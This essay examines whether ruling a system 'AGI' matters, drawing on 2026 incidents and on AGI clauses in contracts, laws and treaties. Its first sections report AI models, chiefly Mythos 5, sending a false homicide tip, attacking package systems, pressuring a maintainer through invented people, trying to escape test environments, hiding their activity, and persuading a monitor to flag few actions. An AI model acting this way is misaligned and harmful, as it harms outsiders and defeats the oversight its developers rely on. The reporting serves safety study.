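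Claude's false homicide tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and told the police on October 7, 81 days after Claude sent it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay "unacceptable." Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this group of incidents as minimal. The company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

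A panel would have correctly ruled that Haiku was not AGI, but the ruling would not have revealed the gap in the instructions or that nobody was checking what the test sent to real websites. A simple program that filled in web forms with invented text could have sent much the same tip.

Software with a single function can fail people too. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the program missed 1,709 (67%). It also flagged 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis.

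One common measure of such a program is how often it gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't, where chance would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but Wong and colleagues found 63%. Doctors also look for sepsis themselves, so they may have caught cases the program missed, and the study doesn't establish how many patients came to harm. But hundreds of hospitals had adopted the program with little independent evidence that it suited their patients. Everyone already knew it wasn't AGI, but the hospitals lacked a trial of it on their own records.

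### What broad ability added

The Epic program would have been harmless in Anthropic's misconfigured test because it can only score patients, but Mythos 5 could use the open connection. When it needed a phone number to register an email address, it tried to find money to pay for one, failed, and got an account another way. Then it published its package and exploited the systems that installed it. In the UK AISI case it researched a project's maintainers and invented people to put pressure on one of them. The runs in Anthropic's four cases lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, with no human help. A system that could program but not plan, or plan but not navigate unfamiliar websites, would probably have got stuck. People who want to measure general ability are therefore right that it affects safety, even if the label "general intelligence" doesn't.

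Broad ability also makes a system harder to test in advance, because it can end up in so many different situations. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed behavior this severe. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Testing for specific dangerous abilities, the usual alternative to asking about AGI, would not have filled this gap. Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 could hack and was measuring how well when the break-in happened, but it didn't know what the model would do when it got stuck.

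The gap may widen as people give AI systems longer tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they could not test this because they lacked details of the training. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says these failures matter outside testing because people increasingly use models for long tasks without supervision.

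A model's skill at arguing can also weaken oversight. Anthropic ran its record of the PyPI attack through a monitor that reviews a model's work afterward. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning had led it to treat the setting as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Newer monitors, which block attempts to leave a test environment as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behavior.

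Ability alone doesn't determine behavior, though. Anthropic tested eight models in two simulations based on the incidents. In the hacking exercise, it counted runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system. In the simulation of ordinary programming work, it counted attempts to escape the test environment.

| Model | Severely harmful act | Tried to leave the environment |
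|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Misbehavior did not simply rise with ability from one generation to the next. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the environment, while Sonnet 4.6, an older model, tried more often than any other. The exact rates are uncertain because Anthropic's automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior and because models that concluded the setting was simulated were correct. Some of the improvement in the newest models may also come from recognizing when they are being tested, as Järviniemi and colleagues suspect of Claude Opus 5.5.

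In Anthropic's simplified copy of the July attack on Hugging Face, the standard version of Opus 4.8 never carried out the attack. A variant that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. The two presumably have much the same general ability, so a panel would have given them the same verdict on general intelligence.

A more capable model may do more damage even if it misbehaves less often. Suppose an older model does something forbidden in 80% of the cases where it gets stuck, causing 1 unit of damage each time. A newer model does so in only 30% of cases but causes 10 units of damage each time. The expected damage per case is 0.8 units for the older model and 3 for the newer one. A developer needs estimates of both the rate and the damage, and wouldn't get either by learning that the newer model was AGI.

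### What past incidents can't reveal

In all these cases, people disputed or denied that the system was AGI, and no system exists that everyone accepts as AGI. The record so far would look the same if the label started to matter only above a level of ability that no system has reached. The cases therefore strongly support taking precautions before anyone establishes whether a system is AGI, but they are only weak evidence that establishing it will never be useful.

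The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. The public has been using systems of this kind for about four years, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If a catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening each year, there would still be about a 66% chance of four years without one (0.9⁴). Even if the chance were 50% a year, there would be about a 6% chance of four years without one. These figures hold only if the yearly chance stays the same, which is hard to believe when abilities are improving this fast.

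There have probably been more cases than are known. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed the January break-in, which the company found only in August. It then searched 481 million records and found no further case as severe. That is reassuring about Anthropic, but not about companies that haven't searched their own records. UK AISI is auditing its past tests for similar behavior.

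Luck and other people's caution also kept the damage small. A maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public, suspicious of it, opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI says that in several cases human vigilance narrowly prevented greater harm, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable system. According to Reporter.gr, Anthropic has warned that the behavior behind the false tip could do far more damage as models become more powerful.

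Some dangers might come without a small incident first. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. In the UK AISI case, however, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public, and one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Investigators could reconstruct all of this because the models did it clumsily and on systems that kept records. A system better at hiding its actions might leave nothing to investigate.

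## Contracts, laws and treaties that turn on the label

A ruling on whether a system was AGI would have prevented little of the harm in the incidents of 2026, but contracts, laws and treaties can attach consequences to the ruling itself. If two companies agree that payments stop when AGI arrives, a ruling that it has arrived ends the payments even if the system behaves exactly as it did the day before. OpenAI and Microsoft had an agreement of this kind for almost seven years.

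### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In July 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. It decided to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse.

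The 36-page contract that Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2019 became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in a lawsuit. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work," according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's charter uses almost the same words. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* reports that OpenAI later said its nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The board would have had to compare a system with people across most paid work, and in 2019 nobody had a way to do that. Microsoft also had to trust a board with an interest in the outcome, since declaring AGI would remove OpenAI's best technology from Microsoft's license.

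The companies later adopted a test that was easier to measure. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement recognized AGI only once OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that this test was added to the older standard of beating people at most commercially valuable work.

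An accountant can check past profits, but this test concerned the ability to make profits, so a verifier would have had to forecast prices, competition and the cost of chips. The test was also a poor measure of general intelligence. A system that did one lucrative task very well might earn $100 billion, while a system with the full range of human abilities might earn little if competitors sold something just as good. In practice the test protected Microsoft, because OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029.

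Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, according to *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement named no members and no criteria. The panel could reject a declaration but apparently could not start a review itself, so it would have nothing to verify unless OpenAI declared AGI.

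Several terms of the deal still depended on the panel's decision. Until AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and remain the only cloud provider selling developers access to OpenAI's models. The companies would stop sharing revenue once the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

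OpenAI and Microsoft had already begun to limit the damage that a dispute over whether AGI had been reached could do. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI itself before any declaration of AGI, the contract limited the computing power it could use, and that limit did not depend on a definition of intelligence.

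In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new investors and a partnership with Amazon, it issued a joint statement with Microsoft saying that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). The companies didn't publish the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether the $100 billion test still applied.

Two months later the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI (2026) said in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft kept its license through 2032 but lost its exclusivity. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

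| Terms | What someone had to decide | Who decided | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Microsoft's license to the technology |
| 2023, as reported | Whether systems can also generate about $100 billion for early investors | Not reported | The same license |
| October 2025 | Whether OpenAI's declaration of AGI is correct | OpenAI first, then an expert panel | Exclusivity, revenue sharing and access to research methods |
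| April 2026 | The date, and whether payments have reached the cap | Anyone with a calendar and the accounts | The end of the license and of the payments |

### Why the companies dropped it

OpenAI said that the new agreement would simplify the partnership and make it more predictable. A payment that ends when experts agree that AGI has arrived is very unpredictable, but Aguilera Briones, whose study of AGI definitions includes this contract as a case, warns against concluding that the clause failed because nobody could verify AGI. The companies did not publish their reasons, and Aguilera Briones finds nothing in the public terms to show that they had judged the trigger unworkable.

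Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, which let OpenAI pursue deals with rivals such as Amazon, and in return it stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resells, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). The companies might have wanted this commercial exchange even if a perfect test for AGI had existed.

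Still, an unverifiable trigger could have led both companies into an expensive dispute. Suppose OpenAI's payments came to $6 billion a year. If the panel verified AGI at the start of 2027, OpenAI would avoid paying $24 billion over the next four years. Both companies would have had good reason to spend heavily on experts and lawyers to win an argument about a definition. Under the April terms, neither can gain anything by winning that argument. OpenAI's total payments are capped at $38 billion, according to a report by The Information that GeekWire cites.

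The newsletter Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the amendment and Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era," and stresses that the order of events is not evidence of a motive. The amendment did make the remark much less consequential. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft would have had to consider whether OpenAI's president was preparing a declaration worth billions of dollars.

The panel might not have found Astra a difficult case, at least under the charter's definition. Claude Fable 5, a strong competitor released a few months earlier, had failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, all of which could be done at a computer. Astra might have done better, but a panel would have wanted a very different result before agreeing that it met the definition. A contractual definition can therefore be good enough to reject a weak claim and still cause trouble later, when a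 system does perhaps half of all paid work well and the parties disagree about how to count the rest.

Altman has since favored another milestone. In October 2025, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin*. An automated researcher is a more specific goal than AGI, and it matters more for safety. But outsiders can't check a claim of success here either if the company defines its target only when it is ready to announce that success.

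### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's charter contains another commitment that depends on AGI, and amending the Microsoft contract does not change it. In 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race with too little time for safety, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

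The charter's condition is harder to verify than the arrival of AGI because it is a forecast. OpenAI would have to estimate a competitor's chances from what the competitor chose to reveal, and judge whether the competitor's values and safety work were good enough. The charter sets out no procedure for making these judgments and gives rivals no right to demand one. OpenAI would decide whether the condition applies, even though it would then have to stop competing.

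If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, no rival can get there first, and the promise can no longer apply. If he is wrong, a rival might be within two years of AGI now, and the promise could apply. OpenAI and Anthropic both released leading models in 2026 and were plainly still competing. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI decided that Anthropic didn't meet the condition or never considered it.

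A better trigger would be something both companies could observe. For instance, two developers could agree that if either's models crossed a stated threshold for automated AI research, both would admit the same outside inspectors. That would give up the charter's most ambitious idea, that one company should help another to win.

### The judge who never had to rule

In February 2024 Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left it, sued the company in a California state court and asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence," as Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* reports. His lawyers alleged "on information and belief" that GPT-4 was an AGI algorithm and so fell outside Microsoft's license, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk thinks GPT-4 is AGI, sues OpenAI*. Lawyers use that phrase for something a party believes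 but doesn't claim to know firsthand.

Musk dropped that suit in June without explanation, just before a scheduled hearing, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against ChatGPT-maker OpenAI without explanation*. He sued again in federal court in August with a broader request. The complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024), asked the court to declare the whole license void. If the court upheld the license, Musk wanted it to declare that GPT-4, GPT-4T, GPT-4o and OpenAI's other next-generation language models were AGI and that Microsoft had no right to them. OpenAI denied that the models were AGI.

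At the trial in spring 2026, the jury instead had to decide whether OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and whether Microsoft had helped, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The Information's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and stopped both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

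On May 18, after about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that they did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal. The trial therefore produced no ruling on whether any model is AGI.

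A court could have decided whether GPT-4 counted as general intelligence under the license. Judges regularly apply vague contractual terms such as "reasonable efforts" and "material change" without a scientific test, and in a civil case they usually need to find only that one side's account is more likely than not. In early 2024 GPT-4 mostly answered one request at a time, so a judge applying the words "highly autonomous" would probably have rejected Musk's claim without hearing much about the nature of intelligence. The ruling would have settled who could use GPT-4 under that license, but not whether the model was intelligent in any wider sense. A judge applying a different contract could have reached a different answer about the same model.

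Musk's request also gave OpenAI a strong reason to argue that its own products were not AGI. If the court had granted the request, OpenAI's largest partner would have lost its rights to the models OpenAI was selling. A company that advertises AGI has the opposite incentive, because it wants the public to believe the claim.

### What lawmakers use instead

Legislators face the same problem, but they can't negotiate privately with everyone their rules affect. Many avoid it by regulating something they can count, usually the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. Laws measure this in arithmetic operations and write the totals as powers of ten because the numbers are so large.

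The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the word "general" but sets a low bar for it. The act covers general-purpose models, meaning those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treated it as a sign that a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate text or certain other media. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk," and regulators presume that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add models trained with less compute for other reasons, such as how many businesses use them. Developers of models in this group must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

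California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

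Inspectors can check a claim about computation far more easily than a claim about intelligence. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 10,000 chips would need 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An inspector with purchase records, electricity bills and access logs could tell whether a company's account was plausible without testing the model.

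But computation is only an input, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. If training became three times as efficient each year, a model that now needs 10²⁶ operations would need only 10²⁵ in about two years, and would no longer meet California's definition despite being just as dangerous. A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which passes on some of the large model's ability with little computation. Nor does heavy computation guarantee general ability, since someone could spend 10²⁶ operations on a model that only predicts the weather.

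Training computation also doesn't account for what happens after training. Astra, for instance, did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with software that let it keep its memory, without any further training. Anthropic's two candidate versions of Mythos 5 differed in how recklessly they behaved, and a count of operations would be very unlikely to reveal that.

The revenue threshold in SB 53 has a similar weakness, because a small company with a very capable model avoids the heaviest duties. The threshold does spare start-ups paperwork that they could not easily afford, and anyone can check it against a company's accounts. Like the $100 billion test in the Microsoft contract, it uses money to measure something else, though California's legislators never claimed that revenue showed how intelligent a model was.

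Abilities are a better guide to danger than computation or revenue, but they are harder to check. A regulator that relies on them has the same difficulty ruling abilities out as OpenAI and Anthropic, and usually depends on tests that the companies run. A sensible arrangement uses computation to decide which developers have to test their models, and the abilities found to decide what they have to do next. Both laws have roughly this structure. Missing a few models matters much less if the computation threshold decides only who has to run tests than if it decides which models are safe.

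Legislators who try to define the most advanced AI face the same problems as researchers who have proposed definitions of AGI. In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to a federal evaluation program. The bill also defines "artificial superintelligence," partly as AI that can match or exceed human performance across most domains, which many people would call AGI. An evaluator applying this definition would have to choose the domains, the people for comparison and the pass mark.

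A US order in 2026 renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in official usage, which made the official term even less connected to what a system can measurably do. The legal definition did not change, so programs that were legally AI before the order still are, with the same duties attached. The new name could cause confusion, because people have used "superintelligence" for decades to mean something far beyond human ability. For example, a treaty that banned "super intelligence" in the American sense would also ban spam filters.

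### Banning something nobody can test for

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. It described superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

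Even a perfect test for superintelligence would be of limited use in enforcing a ban on building it, because the test requires a finished system and the ban is meant to stop anyone from finishing one. Testing a system after training would reveal whether the developer had already broken the law, but that could be too late if the system was as capable as its opponents fear.

Enforcers would therefore have to forbid something that happens earlier. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers consider superintelligence an extreme danger, published a draft treaty that does this. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to keep it in a monitored facility. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second of the kind used in training, so 16 of them would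 need about two years of nonstop work to reach the limit. This would let governments leave clusters of that size or smaller unmonitored without creating an easy way around the treaty.

The drawback is that the treaty would forbid many systems that nobody considers superintelligent. Its limit is a tenth of the computation at which the EU begins to presume systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold, and many models already on sale exceed it. Supporters can defend this as a safety margin, needed because no one knows how much computation superintelligence would take and because training keeps getting more efficient. Opponents can reply that it gives up real benefits, including in medicine, to prevent something that may be much further off. A better definition of superintelligence would do little to settle this disagreement, which is about how large the margin should be.

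A ban could also put the burden of proof on developers, by forbidding all training above some limit unless the developer showed that the result would be safe. Inspectors would then not have to prove that a system is superintelligent. But showing that a system lacks an ability is harder than showing that it has one, and a developer might never convince an honest regulator. Under a strict standard, the rule would become a ban on all training above the limit. If the standard were loose, it would be a licensing system that any confident company could pass.

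Secret programs are a problem for either approach. Large data centers use a lot of power and are hard to hide, and few companies make the most advanced chips, so foreign inspectors have something to look for. A better training method would be much harder to detect, because a few researchers could develop it on permitted equipment. If such methods improved enough, governments would have to lower the limit on computation and eventually monitor ordinary computers. A treaty of this kind could therefore delay development for years, but it couldn't guarantee a permanent ban.

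The label would matter again at the end of the ban, because someone would have to decide that scientists broadly agreed superintelligence was safe. Companies and countries that wanted to build it would have strong reasons to declare that agreement early. As with the original Microsoft contract, the start of the Future of Life Institute's proposed ban can depend on things people can count, but its end depends on a judgment. The drafters could reduce the problem by specifying in advance which body makes that judgment, how its members are chosen, and what evidence it must publish.

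### Who may fix the definition

Aguilera Briones thinks that whoever sets the working definition of AGI holds power, because the definition determines when someone can say "we have arrived." That declaration can change company valuations, start or delay regulation and affect what governments build or buy. Aguilera Briones argues that people rarely treat this as power because they expect scientific progress to settle the definition eventually.

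To examine who controls a definition, Aguilera Briones asks who wrote it, who certifies that a system meets it, and who can revise it. The Microsoft contract shows that these roles can change separately. At first OpenAI both controlled the definition and applied it. Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI would still make the declaration, but outside experts would certify it. In 2026 the companies made the trigger largely irrelevant. Under their safety policies, OpenAI and Anthropic both do their own certification, though Anthropic also keeps a public record of changes and says it wants outside review. In all of these cases, the people who would bear the consequences have no say in certification or revision.

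The companies could renegotiate their definition, but a government that borrowed it for its own law could not take part. Aguilera Briones calls such a government a "definition-taker." The main example is Latin America, where the 19 countries in a regional index produce about 6.6% of the world's economic output but receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI, and have little influence on the benchmarks and standards that others adopt. Aguilera Briones suggests that instead of writing its own definitions, a country could keep enough expertise to dispute an imported one, to certify systems by criteria it can justify to its own public, and to refuse revisions. Keeping that expertise is much cheaper than building data centers.

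This argument could undervalue the advantages of shared definitions. If every country measured computation differently, companies would face dozens of incompatible rules and nobody could compare the results. Aguilera Briones accepts shared standards as long as governments can question them. The study discloses that its recommendations would benefit its author's wider research program on how countries govern algorithms.

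The argument fits the Microsoft contract better than it fits most law. A country whose rules refer to 10²⁵ operations or to help with biological weapons doesn't adopt anyone's idea of AGI, but it does adopt a threshold that somebody else chose, so it has reason to ask who chose it and how often they revise it. Companies have the most power to define AGI where officials write the word into a policy without defining it.

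Aguilera Briones argues that a definition has to come first only where the category itself triggers a consequence, such as a payment, a legal duty or a verdict that AGI has arrived. Researchers can study whether models deceive people, whether people can still correct them, or whether they have catastrophic abilities without settling whether any of those models is AGI.
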